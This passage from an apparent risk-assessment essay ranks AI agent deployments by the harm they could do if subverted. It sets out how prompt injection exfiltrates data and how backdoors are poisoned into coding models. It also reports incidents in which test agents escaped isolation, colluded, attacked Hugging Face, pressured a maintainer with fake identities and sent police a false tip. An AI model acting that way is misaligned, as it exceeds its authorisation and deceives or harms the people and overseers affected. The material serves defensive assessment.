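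The programmer Simon Willison described the best-known combination of this kind in *The lethal trifecta for AI agents* (2025). He warns that an attacker can easily steal data from an agent that has access to private data, exposure to untrusted content and a way to communicate externally. The attacker puts instructions in the untrusted content, a technique called prompt injection. It works because language models cannot reliably tell such instructions from those of their operator. The agent may then collect the private data and send it out.

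The outbound channel is easy to overlook. Loading an image from a web address can send out stolen data in the address, and so can a link that the user clicks. Willison's examples include GitHub's official MCP server, which met all three conditions by itself. It could read public issues, which anyone can file, open private repositories, and create pull requests (proposed code changes) that exposed what it had read. More often, a user connects tools from several sources without noticing that together they meet all three conditions.

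Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025) turns this idea into a design rule. Until researchers can reliably detect and refuse prompt injection, an agent working without supervision should have at most two of these properties in one session:

- It can process untrustworthy inputs.
- It can access sensitive systems or private data.
- It can change state or communicate externally.

"Change state" means altering something, such as a file or an order, so the rule covers sabotage as well as theft. Meta applies the rule to an email assistant that reads incoming mail, searches the inbox and sends replies. The developer could accept mail only from trusted senders, remove the sensitive data, or have a person check each reply to an unfamiliar address. An agent can also change configuration during a session. For example, it could browse the web, then lose its ability to communicate before it opens internal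 systems. It has to browse first, because withdrawing access to data does not remove what the agent has already read. Parkinson and colleagues therefore count every property the agent has had since the session began.

Meta's diagram of the rule had marked the combination of untrustworthy inputs and changing state as safe, but Willison's November 2025 post *New prompt injection papers* pointed out that this combination can cause harm without any private data. An agent that reads public comments and can post from a company's social media account could be made to publish a false profit warning. Meta describes the rule as a supplement to least privilege and says that it is not sufficient protection against other threats.

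Another reason not to rely on the rule for a ranking by consequence is that exposure to untrusted content affects how likely an outsider is to hijack the agent, while the other two properties determine how much harm a hijacked agent can do. One of Meta's examples that satisfies the rule is an internal coding agent that can change live systems but reads only filtered, trustworthy data. If its model contained a backdoor, it could do as much harm as the same agent without the filter, so the two should have the same rank.

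### Systems that only advise

A deployment with no power to act can still do harm through people who trust it, so its reach includes what those people have the authority to do. Stein (2026) observes in *How are AI agents used?* that a misaligned agent limited to reasoning tools can deceive its users but cannot act itself. Suppose 5,000 employees put their IT questions to a text-only assistant, and one of them administers the customer database. A subverted assistant could answer everyone else correctly and give the administrator a command that opens the database to outsiders.

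Bad advice from an agent has already led to a data exposure. According to the tutorial site hackernoobtips (2026), an agent at Meta posted an answer on an internal forum in March 2026 without human approval. The answer was wrong and set off a chain of events that exposed company and user data to unauthorised employees for about two hours. Meta gave the incident its second-highest severity level. This appears to have been an error rather than a hijacking, and the agent not only gave the advice but posted it itself. Still, the exposure went far beyond what a forum post could do directly.

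People don't follow every suggestion, so a map that assumes they do would put ordinary chatbots in the top tier. The test for arrows through people helps avoid this. A marketing employee who knows the product can spot a false claim in a drafted email, so the drafting assistant gains little reach through that employee. An administrator who pastes in commands without understanding them can't catch a harmful one. An assistant's rank should depend mainly on the most powerful people who routinely act on its answers without checking them. The number of users also matters if one false answer, such as a link to a fake login page, would work on all of them.

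An assessor should also confirm that only people read the output. *Demystifying and Detecting Agentic Workflow Injection Vulnerabilities in GitHub Actions* (2026) examines 1,033 AI-assisted steps in automated software workflows. In one of the two patterns it identifies, an outsider plants text in an issue or comment, the text influences the agent's output, and a later script uses that output. A system that only suggests labels for bug reports can therefore also have the script's authority.

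### Official advice and actual use

In May 2026, Australia's ASD's ACSC and five other cyber agencies from the Five Eyes countries (Australia, Canada, New Zealand, the UK and the US) published *Careful adoption of agentic AI services*. The guidance tells organisations never to give agents broad or unrestricted access, especially to sensitive data or critical systems. It also advises using them only for "low-risk and non-sensitive tasks". The Canadian Centre for Cyber Security's edition, *Careful adoption of agentic AI* (2026), last updated in September, keeps that restriction.

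The guidance illustrates privilege risks with a procurement agent that has broad access to financial systems, email and contracts. Its operator reviewed these permissions only once, at deployment. An attacker who compromises a minor tool in the agent's workflow can then use the agent to change contracts and approve payments. The logs look normal because a trusted agent carried out each step. A ranking that scored the minor tool only by its own function would put it near the bottom.

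Structural risks come from the connections between agents, tools and the outside world. In the agencies' example, a small flaw in how agents hand over tasks overloads a system. The overload leads one agent to pick a malicious tool, which then compromises another agent. The agencies recommend classifying each action by impact, likelihood and reversibility. W uses impact and reversibility.

Another of the agencies' scenarios shows a weakness in the advice about low-risk tasks. An agent does the routine job of installing security patches, but it has write access across the file system, so a malicious insider can get it to delete the firewall logs. An organisation that judged only the task would probably approve this agent, so it would do better to check what else the agent's permissions allow.

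Agents already seem to be used well beyond what the guidance advises. According to its own opening, they increasingly operate across critical infrastructure and defence. Stein studied 177,436 publicly available agent tools created between November 2024 and February 2026. In that period, tools that change something, rather than only reading or analysing, rose from 27% to 65% of use. Stein estimated use from downloads, so the figures don't show how often agents call a tool or what permissions they have when they do. Most of these tools are for medium-stakes work such as editing files, but tools for financial transactions, where the stakes can be much higher, are growing fast.

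Many agents also do more than their tasks require. In *SkillScope*, Wu, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested 68,312 skills, add-on packages of instructions and code for agents, and found that 6,590 (9.6%) took actions that the user's request did not authorise or need. One skill was supposed to chart a user's working sessions, but its instructions also had the agent send the report, network settings and command history to an outside Telegram account.

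That figure probably understates excess authority, because it counts only actions that skills take and omits unused permissions. Data on human accounts suggest that the unused part could be large. Oso, which sells authorisation software, reports in its *Least Privilege Research Report 2026* (2026) that 2.4 million users left 96% of their permissions unused over 90 days. An agent that runs under an employee's account inherits all of that employee's permissions. A hijacker can use any of them, so W has to include even those the agent has never used.

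## How autonomy and speed increase the damage

W measures only the worst single action, so it leaves out harm that builds up through repetition. An agent that can refund at most €500 at a time has a low W, but it could issue thousands of false refunds over a weekend. How much harm builds up depends on the agent's speed and on its autonomy, meaning how far it acts without a person approving or checking each step.

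### Two effects of autonomy

Autonomy makes a harmful action more likely, because an agent that runs longer without a check has more chances to go wrong. Suppose each step has a probability p of being harmful, independently of the others. The probability of at least one harmful action in T unchecked steps is then:

1 − (1 − p)^T

With p at 0.1%, this is about 1% over 10 steps, 10% over 100 and 63% over 1,000.

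Autonomy also increases how much harm an agent does before someone or something stops it. The time from its first harmful action to that point is called the time to interruption. A hijacked agent that needs approval for every payment might get one false payment through, or none. If nobody checks its work until accountants reconcile the books at the end of the month, it could make thousands of false payments. Only this increase in harm belongs in a ranking by consequence, which assumes that subversion has already happened.

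Existing formulas do not always keep the two effects apart. Nagaraj and Lee (2026), in *Agentic AI Systems and Financial Stability*, adapt the formula banks use for expected losses on loans. Both work in the US Federal Reserve system, though they write in a personal capacity. For one kind of harm, they estimate:

Expected harm ≈ probability of harmful action × severity given harm × blast radius

The formula above gives the probability term, with T as the number of steps before review. Severity is the size of the harm multiplied by 1 − ψ, where ψ is the chance that someone detects the harm in time and can then repair it. Nagaraj and Lee use "blast radius" to mean how much an action can affect, such as the number of accounts, which is closer to reach as defined earlier.

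T therefore affects only the probability of a harmful action. That works well enough for an agent that rarely makes mistakes, because a run with one harmful action usually has no others. But a subverted agent may act harmfully at every step, in which case the probability reaches 1 after the first step and stays there. An agent that someone stops after a minute would then score the same as one that runs for a month, unless the assessor had already accounted for the delay in stopping the agent when estimating severity. Using a separate term for that delay is safer.

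Nagaraj and Lee also give a good reason not to estimate that delay from ordinary errors. A capable attacker suppresses logs and races the people trying to repair the damage, so detection gets worse as the possible harm grows. A company that usually spots a misread invoice within a day might take much longer to spot a forged one. In a simulation with invented parameters, attacks caused 3% of all episodes but 98% of the worst 1%.

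### How harm accumulates

For harm that comes from repeating similar actions, the total is:

H = min(r × l × t, K)

Here r is the number of actions per hour, l is the loss per action, t is the number of hours until interruption, and K is any hard cap, meaning a limit the agent cannot change or get around.

Suppose a subverted payments agent can steal money by making 40 payments of $5,000 each per hour, and someone discovers the theft after six hours. The loss is 40 × $5,000 × 6 = $1.2 million. If the bank limits each payment to $1,000, the loss falls to $240,000. If the bank instead caps the daily total at $50,000, the loss is $50,000, provided all six hours fall on the same day.

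| Limit enforced by the bank | Loss after 1 hour | Loss after 6 hours | Loss after 3 full days |
|---|---|---|---|
| $5,000 per payment | $200,000 | $1,200,000 | $14,400,000 |
| $1,000 per payment | $40,000 | $240,000 | $2,880,000 |
| $5,000 per payment and $50,000 per day | $50,000 | $50,000 | $150,000 |

Finding the theft after one hour instead of six saves $1 million if there is no daily cap, but saves nothing if there is one, because the thief reaches the cap in 15 minutes. Faster detection is therefore most valuable where nothing else limits the loss. The account balance is also a limit, and it might well stop the theft before the loss reaches the $14.4 million in the table.

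The figure for r should be the fastest rate that the bank and the software allow, which may be far above the agent's normal pace. A limit on the size of each payment does little to reduce the loss unless something also limits the number of payments. If the agent makes 40 payments an hour only because that is how many invoices usually arrive, a hijacker facing the $1,000 limit could make 200 smaller payments an hour and steal as much as before.

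Time to interruption also depends on how quickly the attacker steals. Forty false payments an hour would probably attract attention, but one a day might not. An attacker who took $5,000 a day for a year would collect about $1.8 million, more than in the six-hour theft, while staying well below the daily cap. An assessor should consider several rates of theft, estimate how long each would go unnoticed, and use the largest total loss.

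In this ranking, blast radius is the total harm a subverted deployment can do before it is contained. It is at least W, because one action can do more harm than repetition could add. Interrupting the system does not limit harm that a single action completes, such as publishing a customer database. Nagaraj and Lee prove a version of this within their model, where no amount of spending on detection or recovery can make the risk of irreversible harm acceptable, so the operator has to prevent the action. Their proof assumes that reviewers cannot intercept the irreversible action, so it does not apply where a person has to approve that action first. This is one reason to examine what people do at each level of autonomy.

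### Five levels of autonomy

*Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (Feng, McDonald and Zhang, 2025) defines five levels by the role of the user, who can be a person or another AI agent. The times in the last column below follow from the controls users have at each level and are not estimates from the paper.

| Level | User's role | What the user does | Likely time to interruption |
|---|---|---|---|
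| 1 | Operator | Directs the work; the agent acts only on request or after the user accepts its suggestion | Close to zero, if the user recognises the harmful step |
| 2 | Collaborator | Plans and works alongside the agent, and can take over at any time | Seconds or minutes while the user watches; longer while the two work on separate tasks |
| 3 | Consultant | Gives feedback when the agent asks; can pause it but may be unable to take over | Until the next consultation, or until the user happens to check |
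| 4 | Approver | Signs off consequential actions and supplies things the agent lacks, such as passwords | Zero for an action that the user refuses to approve; for other actions, until someone notices the damage |
| 5 | Observer | Reads activity logs and can only switch the agent off | Until someone reads the logs, understands them and uses the switch |

*TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)* (2026), which sorts a company's in-house agents into risk tiers, adopts these levels and calls for stricter governance at the higher ones.

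The levels describe how developers design an agent to behave, and subversion can change that behaviour. At levels 3 and 4, the agent may decide when to consult the user or which actions need approval. A hijacked agent can stop asking, which turns a level 4 agent into a level 5 one. The level is reliable only if separate software holds back each payment until a person releases it. An assessor can often check for this in the code that runs the agent, and *Measuring AI Agent Autonomy* proposes scoring autonomy from that code without running the agent. Feng and colleagues accept code inspection as a first step but warn that it cannot capture how users and agents interact.

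Approval and supervision can also seem similar but affect the delay differently. *Resilience Meets Autonomy* (Sharma and Pursiainen, 2026), a study of AI in critical infrastructure, distinguishes systems that cannot proceed without human approval from systems that act alone while a supervisor watches and can override them. It reserves approval for high-consequence decisions, such as restoring a service after a failure. A supervisor can step in only after the system has begun to act, and may respond even more slowly if overloaded with alerts. Some tasks, such as balancing the load on a power grid, can require action within milliseconds. This is too fast for either arrangement, so the protection has to come from safety limits built into the system.

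### How much autonomy agents have in practice

Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) measures how long Claude Code, the company's coding agent, works in real use before it finishes, asks a question or the user interrupts it. The median was around 45 seconds. The longest 0.1% of these stretches grew from under 25 minutes to over 45 minutes between October 2025 and January 2026. The payments agent described above would make at most one payment in 45 seconds but 30 payments, worth $150,000, in 45 minutes. The median is therefore a poor guide to the harm that could build up in the longest stretches.

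Users also gave Claude Code more freedom as they gained experience. New users had it approve every action automatically in about 20% of sessions, rising to more than 40% after 750 sessions. But experienced users interrupted it more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for newer users. Anthropic interprets this as a move from approving each action to monitoring the work and stepping in when necessary. Such a move affects time to interruption because the user checks an action at some point after it happens instead of before.

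Anthropic had Claude infer users' reasons for interrupting an agent from a sample of 500,000 interruptions. The most common reason was to supply missing technical context or corrections (32%), followed by the agent being slow, stuck or excessive (17%). These are reactions to visible problems with the work, so a subverted agent that completes its task well while stealing data would give the user no such reason to step in.

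The study also sampled 998,481 tool calls by agents that other companies had built on Anthropic's models. About 73% appeared to involve a person in some way, although this is an upper bound because the classifier sometimes found human involvement where there was none. The share was 87% for the simplest tasks and 67% for the most complex ones, where step-by-step approval is least practical.

Only 0.8% of the sampled actions appeared to be irreversible. That figure describes normal use, but a hijacker can choose any action the agent's permissions allow. Waghmare and Sufi found that irreversible actions are much more common among the tools available to agents.

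### Whether approval catches harmful actions

Anthropic's figures measure how often people are involved, but not how often they would catch a harmful action. The 93% approval rate that Parkinson and colleagues cite doesn't measure that either. Measuring it properly would require planting harmful requests among ordinary ones and counting how many of the harmful ones people refuse.

Feng and colleagues list several ways approval could fail. Users who rarely have to think about a request may start approving everything, and a misaligned agent could exploit this to get riskier actions approved. They also point out that an agent that needs only one simple approval to do something dangerous is about as risky as one that needs none.

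Even a poor approver can greatly limit repeated harm. Suppose the approver catches each false payment with probability q and shuts the agent down after the first catch. On average, (1 − q)/q false payments get through before the shutdown. If q is 50%, one payment gets through. If q is 10%, nine do, for a loss of $45,000 instead of $1.2 million. But the same 10% approver would let a single catastrophic action through nine times out of ten, so approval is a much weaker defence against W than against accumulated harm.

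This calculation rests on two optimistic assumptions. The first is that every false payment is equally easy to catch, but a hijacker would try to make false payments look like the ones the approver usually accepts. The second is that the approver stops the agent after catching one. An approver who thinks the false payment is a mistake may just reject it, which leaves the agent free to try again.

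### Scale and delay in three incidents

The next three incidents happened in July 2026 during tests of AI systems. In each one, agents took unauthorised actions, and no outside attacker was involved.

The largest of these incidents was the intrusion at Hugging Face by agents that OpenAI was evaluating. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) found that about 1,200 agents, which OpenAI had meant to isolate from one another, exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 of them joined the attack. Hugging Face's reconstruction, excerpted in skybrian's *A technical timeline of the July 2026 attack on Hugging Face*, covers about 17,600 actions between 9 and 13 July, or roughly 160 an hour. The r in the accumulation formula therefore has to count every copy of an agent that can act at the same time.

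According to Willison, in *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack*, the intruders had administrator rights over several groups of Hugging Face's servers in under 13 hours. OpenAI took much longer to notice. Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*, reports that the attack peaked between 11 and 13 July, that an internal tool first raised an alert on 19 July, and that OpenAI found evidence that its own agents were responsible on 20 July. On 15 July OpenAI still did not know of its role, and on 17 July it contacted Hugging Face as a worried customer.

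The attack had stopped about a week before OpenAI discovered it. METR found that activity wound down after many of the agents' runs ended on 12 July, but could not establish why so many ended then. Hugging Face had meanwhile detected the intrusion itself and removed the intruders. At the same pace, the agents would have taken roughly 27,000 more actions by 20 July. An assessor who counted only the harm that occurred would miss how much events outside the operator's control had limited it.

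However, the number of actions is a poor measure of the harm. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) describes unauthorised access to a limited set of internal datasets and several credentials, with no evidence that anyone had tampered with its public models. Most of the 17,600 actions presumably achieved little by themselves. The accumulation formula suits false payments, which each cost about the same, much better than it suits an intrusion in which a few steps cause nearly all the damage. The attack had spread over a weekend, and the company said it had changed its alerts so that a serious signal reaches a responder within minutes on any day of the week.

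The second test, at the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), involved far fewer actions. In 10 of 122 runs, agents took a total of 19 unsanctioned actions against real people and organisations. The activity lasted from 25 to 28 July, according to the technical paper quoted in Willison's *Incident Report* (2026), and AISI knows of no real-world harm. Its security team contained the incident within about an hour of discovering it. Scientific American's *AI agents went rogue again* reports that AISI had no purpose-built monitoring to watch the evaluation in real time. Better monitoring could have ended the incident up to three days sooner, whereas a faster off-switch would have saved at most an hour.

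Human approval also worked once in this incident. An agent tried to add malicious code to an open-source project and used fake identities to press the project's maintainer to accept it. The legal news service Out-Law reported that the maintainer caught the code and refused. One success does not show how often human approval works, and a maintainer who reviews code routinely is better placed to spot a problem than an employee who clicks through permission prompts. But the maintainer had to resist deliberate pressure, which ordinary approvers seldom face.

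The remaining incident was a single action. On 18 July, Anthropic's model Claude Haiku 4.5 sent Philadelphia police a false tip about an unsolved homicide while generating and carrying out example tasks on randomly chosen web pages, according to Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026). Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Its Claude Model Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (2026) adds that Anthropic's instructions ruled out several kinds of action but not submitting forms. The police marked the tip as spam and did not investigate it. They called the two-month delay in detecting and reporting the incident "unacceptable".

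Those two months matter because nobody at Anthropic could have stopped the model from sending another tip. They are not a time to interruption in the same sense as the six hours in the payments example, since the tip was complete once the model had sent it. The delay would have mattered much more if the model had sent such tips every day, or if detectives had acted on the first one.

Anthropic has since introduced a classifier that looks for attempts to escape a test environment or for unexpected internet access, as described in *Improving our alignment and security efforts*. When it flags either, it blocks the action before it runs, ends the task and alerts a person. Because no person has to react first, the time to interruption is close to zero for whatever the classifier recognises. It might not have caught the false tip, because that model was supposed to be using the web.

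### When a supervised system should rank higher

Under some tiering schemes, autonomy alone can raise a system's tier. *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (Toh and Jain, 2026) uses tiers to decide who may have access to a system, and gives each system the highest tier it reaches on any of four measures. A system that works for long periods with authority over outside actions moves towards the top tier even if its capabilities suggest a lower one. Toh and Jain's reason is that autonomy multiplies the consequences of any misuse or malfunction.

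Autonomy and speed multiply the harm a subverted system can do, but a supervised system with great reach can still do far more harm than an autonomous one with little, because a trivial consequence multiplied by a large number may still be small. Suppose an agent sends meeting reminders without supervision. A hijacker makes it send 1,000 false reminders an hour for three days, and each one wastes $2 of someone's time. The harm is $144,000. In the same company, a treasury assistant prepares transfers of up to $20 million, and an employee approves each one. A single false transfer of $20 million that gets past the employee does about 139 times as much harm as the false reminders.

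Anthropic's data show that more autonomous actions are not always riskier. Claude scored groups of similar actions from 1 to 10 for risk and for autonomy. Sending meeting reminders scored 7.6 for autonomy and 1.7 for risk, while moving containers of reactive chemicals in a laboratory scored 2.9 for autonomy and 4.8 for risk. The scores are rough comparisons, and Claude could not always distinguish real actions from simulated ones. Feng and colleagues define the two properties separately, so an agent that can only use a calculator may run all day without supervision and still have little power to affect anything.

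Autonomy still matters. If the treasury assistant could make the same transfers without approval, a hijacker would not need to trick anyone into approving them and could make several before anyone noticed. If two deployments have the same reach and limits, the more autonomous one should normally rank higher. An assessor can account for this by ranking deployments on blast radius and using the autonomy level only to help estimate the time to interruption.

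The harder problem is how much credit to give the employee who approves the transfers. Full credit would put the treasury assistant near the bottom of the ranking only because one person is expected to pay attention. But if the assessor gives no credit, the assistant is ranked as if it acted alone, and adding a careful check would not lower its position. The reach map's test for people can help here. The approval deserves credit if the employee compares each transfer with a contract that the assistant cannot alter, but very little if the employee sees only the assistant's own summary. When the assessor cannot tell which is happening, it makes sense to calculate the blast radius both with and without the approval. If the two figures are far apart, the approval itself needs testing.

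## When many deployments share one model

Blast radius describes one deployment at a time. A ranking built on it alone misses correlated failure, where many deployments fail at once from one cause, such as a compromised model they share. Each deployment may be too small to attract attention, even though together they could do more harm than any single deployment at the top of the list.

Suppose 10,000 small firms each run a bookkeeping agent that could lose its firm $20,000 if someone subverted it, and an electricity utility runs an agent that could do $50 million of harm. In a ranking of single deployments, the utility's agent scores 2,500 times as high as any bookkeeping agent, and a regulator would reasonably examine it first.

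If each of the 10,000 bookkeeping agents has an independent 1% chance of failing in a year, about 100 firms would lose a total of about $2 million. That total would vary little, staying between $1.6 million and $2.4 million (80 to 120 firms) in roughly 95% of years. If all the agents run on one model with a backdoor that triggers everywhere, the loss would be $200 million, four times what the utility could lose. The backdoor would match the utility's loss even if it triggered at only 2,500 of the firms.

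The difference may not show up in the average loss. A 1% yearly chance that the backdoor triggers everywhere gives an expected loss of $2 million a year, the same as the independent failures. But with the backdoor, most years would cost nothing, and one year in 100 would cost $200 million.

An attacker also has a reason to strike all the firms at once. If the attacker robbed them one by one, a victim could discover the backdoor and warn the others, who could then stop using the model.

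### How to rank models and suppliers

Models and suppliers therefore need a ranking of their own, which an organisation can compute from a register of its deployments. For each deployment, the register should record the blast radius, the model and its version, the model's developer, and the company that sold the product. Let D(m) be the set of deployments that depend on model m, either directly or through another product. The model's score is:

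C(m) = Σ B(d | m), summed over every deployment d in D(m)

B(d | m) is the blast radius of deployment d if model m is subverted, with no credit for safeguards that also rely on m. For example, a company might have a second AI system review everything its coding agent writes. If both run on the same model, the reviewer might let the coding agent's flaws through, so the assessor should score the coding agent as if nobody reviewed its work.

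A company's register might look like this, with invented figures:

| Deployment | Blast radius | Model | Developer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Treasury assistant | $20 million | A | North |
| Coding agent | $12 million | B | South |
| Support agent | $2 million | B | South |
| Payments agent | $1 million | B | South |
| Recruitment screener | $9 million | C | South |

The treasury assistant ranks first among deployments, and its model ranks first among models, with $20 million against $15 million for model B and $9 million for model C. But South ranks first among developers, with $24 million. An intruder in South's systems, or one batch of poisoned text that South uses to train both of its models, could affect all four deployments that depend on South. The company can calculate the same total for anything else its deployments share, such as a tool server or a login service.

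Adding up the harm each deployment could do counts money twice if two agents could empty the same bank account. The total may be too low if deployments fail simultaneously, because the failures can require the same repair staff and disable each other's backups. It also assumes that every deployment encounters the backdoor's trigger, which is reasonable for a worst-case estimate but not for a forecast.

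A larger problem is that each company sees only its own register, so none of the 10,000 small firms could discover from it that the others use the same model. The developer knows who its direct customers are, but usually not what permissions they have given their agents. Only someone who can combine many registers, such as a regulator, can calculate the $200 million.

### A poisoned coding agent

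Banerjee and Aarne open *AI Integrity* with a hypothetical case of this kind. It is late 2028, and AI coding agents write about 95% of new code at the top US technology companies. Chinese intelligence officers use targeted phishing emails to steal the credentials of several engineers at a leading AI company. From inside its systems, they learn what kinds of text its data filters let through. They then fill public code repositories with poisoned examples that will pass the filters, and the company trains its next coding agent on them.

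The finished agent writes exploitable bugs only when it sees signs of American software, such as naming styles that federal contractors use. The bugs are subtle, and the agent adds them so rarely that its output looks no worse than other AI-written code. Banks, defence contractors and government agencies deploy the code, and the attackers use the flaws to get into payment systems, military systems and industrial controls. Researchers at the AI company don't discover the backdoor for nine months. By then nobody can tell safe code from compromised code, so every system updated in those months is suspect, and government and industry rewrite years of work.

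Some of these steps have much better support than others:

| Step | Evidence | Conjecture |
|---|---|---|
| AI writes nearly all new code | Banerjee and Aarne cite 25–30% at major technology companies, and a leading developer who said AI wrote all of his code in December 2025 | That a handful of agents write it for the whole economy |
| Attackers get text into a model's training data | In 2025 a security researcher known as Pliny the Liberator planted text in public repositories that let users bypass DeepSeek R1's safety guardrails | That attackers could steal a company's filtering rules and defeat them |
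| A little poison installs a backdoor | Souly and colleagues needed about 250 documents, in models of up to 13 billion parameters | That it works in a frontier model and produces subtle bugs |
| The model passes its tests | Hu and colleagues' poisoned models matched clean ones on general benchmarks | That it would also pass a search aimed at backdoors |
| The flaws stay hidden for nine months while attackers exploit them widely | None | All of it |
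| Owners have to rewrite years of code | None | All of it |

Every step in this scenario has to happen, so the whole is less likely than its least likely step. But a ranking by consequence depends on how far one model's output could spread, not on how probable the scenario is. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *The Invisible Backbone* describes a real incident that gives some idea of that spread. In July 2025, an attacker put malicious instructions into the official version of Amazon Q Developer, a coding assistant with 964,000 installations. The instructions failed to run only because of a syntax error. The attacker tampered with the product, not the model's training, and not every installation would have received the bad version. Even so, one change to one supplier's product nearly ran on a very large number of machines.

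The final step seems the weakest. Owners could first check the systems that would do the most harm, and AI can help them search. According to Americans for Responsible Innovation, Anthropic says its Mythos model has found thousands of serious vulnerabilities in existing software. Still, if one million engineers each accepted 50 lines a day from the poisoned agent, nine months of work (about 190 working days) would leave 9.5 billion lines to check. The owners would also need a model they trusted more than the one that wrote the code.

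The accumulation formula from the previous section also undercounts the harm in this scenario. It includes harm only until someone stops the system, but flawed code keeps causing harm after its owner withdraws the agent that wrote it. For coding agents, the time to interruption should run until the owner has found and repaired the code.

### Spread between connected agents

Agents can also fail together because they rely on each other's work, even if they run on different models. *Recursive Governance* (Narayanan and Nagaraj, July 2026) models how trouble in one agent should affect the status of the others, with financial institutions in mind.

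Their model has two inputs. The first is a directed graph of an institution's agents, where an arrow from u to v means that v uses u's output or calls u as a tool. Software builds the graph by scanning each agent's configuration file, which lists the agents it depends on. The graph can't contain loops, so when agents feed back into one another, the model uses a separate copy of each agent for each round. The second input is the state of each agent, mainly whether it passes a set of behavioural tests.

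The model uses this to give each agent one of three statuses. An agent that fails its own tests is Failed. An agent that passes is still Blocked if any agent it depends on, however far upstream, is Failed. The rest are Validated and may run.

The model also shows how deeply an agent is caught up in the failure. It starts from a risk score for the agent alone and adds 15 points for every Failed agent upstream and 5 for every Blocked one:

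Composite score = own score + 15 × (Failed agents upstream) + 5 × (Blocked agents upstream)

Narayanan and Nagaraj tested the model in a simulation with 17 invented agents and 15 arrows. They forced the agent that coordinates trades to fail. An agent that monitors position limits depended on it, another that sends alerts about breached limits depended on the monitor, and one that formats reports depended on the alerts. The report formatter's score rose from 4.8 to 29.8 because it had one Failed agent and two Blocked ones upstream. The failure blocked six agents in total, and the other 10 kept running.

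This result confirms only that the software follows the rule, because the rule guarantees the result. The simulation includes no data on how often a corrupted output corrupts the next agent, and in practice some agents would notice bad data or hardly use it. Blocking also has drawbacks. In the simulation, it switches off alerts about breached limits just when the agent that coordinates trades cannot be trusted.

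The graph model has two larger gaps when used to rank systems by the harm they could do if subverted. First, it changes an agent's status when the agent fails a test, when its written reasoning drifts too far from an approved baseline, or when the provider releases a new version of the underlying model. A backdoored agent may trigger none of these changes while its backdoor is dormant. Second, the graph's arrows run only between agents, so two agents that share a poisoned model but never exchange data appear unconnected. This second gap looks easy to fix, because the scan already records which model each agent uses. An institution could add every underlying model to the graph, with an arrow to each agent that runs on it. A fault in one of those models would then block all the agents that run on it and everything downstream of them.

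### The CrowdStrike outage

The best-measured case of one supplier's fault spreading comes from conventional software rather than AI. On 19 July 2024, the security company CrowdStrike sent a faulty configuration update to software that many large organisations run on their Windows computers. The computers crashed and could not restart normally. CrowdStrike withdrew the update after 78 minutes, but Microsoft estimated that about 8.5 million devices had crashed.

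Those devices made up less than 1% of all Windows machines, yet airlines cancelled thousands of flights and hospitals postponed appointments. Parametrix, which insures against such outages, estimated direct losses of $5.4 billion for the 500 largest US companies, excluding Microsoft. So many of the affected machines did important work that their number was a poor guide to the harm. This is why C(m) adds up blast radii instead of counting deployments. A short time to interruption did not prevent the losses, because staff had to repair many of the computers by hand, which took days.

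The losses from the outage are not an upper limit on the harm from subverting a supplier like CrowdStrike, because an attack through the same channel could have been worse. The faulty update was obvious within minutes, but an attacker could have kept the computers running and quietly copied data from them for months. An attacker could also have chosen the worst possible day or targeted only the most important machines. CrowdStrike caused the crash by accident, had every reason to help and explained how to repair it. Owners could trust their computers again after the repair, whereas after an attack they would have had to ask what else the intruder had changed.

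### Rules that rank suppliers

The EU's Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA), which has applied since January 2025, requires regulators to rank technology suppliers to banks, insurers, investment firms and other financial firms. Each firm must keep a register of its technology contracts and identify which support critical or important functions. A function counts as critical or important if disrupting it would materially damage the firm's finances, the continuity of its services or its ability to meet the conditions of its licence.

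Three EU supervisory authorities, for banking, insurance and securities markets, collect the registers and decide which suppliers are critical. DORA gives them four criteria:

- how badly a large failure at the supplier would affect financial services, given how many firms it serves and how large their assets are
- how important those firms are to the financial system
- how far firms depend on the supplier for critical or important functions, including through subcontractors
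- how hard it would be to replace the supplier.

The procedure is close to the calculation of C(m), with the regulator combining registers that no single firm can see. ESMA's *The European Supervisory Authorities designate critical ICT third-party providers* (2025) announced the first results on 18 November 2025. The list has 19 suppliers, according to TLT's *EU regulators designate critical ICT third-party providers under DORA*, and includes cloud companies, data centre operators and telecommunications firms. Each supplier gets a lead overseer from one of the three authorities. Morgan Lewis' *DORA EU regulators announce list of critical ICT third party providers* (2025) explains that the authorities can then examine the supplier's security, incident reporting and use of subcontractors.

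No specialist AI developer, such as OpenAI or Anthropic, is on that list. Google Cloud and Microsoft are, and both sell access to AI models, but it is less clear how far oversight of their cloud services extends to how they train models. Officials who met in Paris on 2 December 2026 indicated that specialist AI developers could come under direct supervision, according to Business Quarter's *European regulators consider direct AI supervision* (2026). PayTechLaw's *European Supervisory Authorities publish list of critical ICT third‑party providers* notes that suppliers not on the list can volunteer for oversight, and puts the oversight staff at about 30 people, which is few for 19 large companies. The UK's parallel scheme covers nine suppliers, including BlackRock and Bloomberg, according to Wraight's *Treasury designates BlackRock, Bloomberg and three more firms as critical third parties*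 (2026).

DORA's criteria suit outages better than subversion. The difficulty of replacing a supplier largely determines how long an outage lasts, so it belongs in a ranking of outages. But it is a poor measure of the harm a poisoned model does before anyone knows about it. If banks could switch AI models in an afternoon, the developer of their current model would score low on that criterion, even if a backdoor in the model had been sending their customers' data to an attacker for a year.

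A list of suppliers can also make firms look less dependent on one another than they are. DFSA's *Frontier and agentic AI* (2026), a paper from the regulator of Dubai's international financial centre, warns that a firm may buy from many companies without seeing that they all depend on one set of models, infrastructure and login services. A bank might buy fraud detection from one company and a customer chatbot from another without realising that both products run on the same model. Using the model for different purposes does not reduce the risk much. EconoTimes' *ECB finds shared AI providers pose risks to financial stability* (2026) reports that European Central Bank research reached that conclusion about shared AI technology in general.

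DFSA also points out that defensive actions can add to the disruption. If 50 banks learn on the same morning that their shared model has a backdoor, each would be right to switch it off, but together they might halt fraud checks across a whole market. A model's score should therefore include the harm from switching it off, at least for deployments that have no fallback. DFSA says that no single firm or jurisdiction can fully assess these effects. Its paper is research and creates no duties for the firms DFSA regulates.

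### The proposal to make AI critical infrastructure

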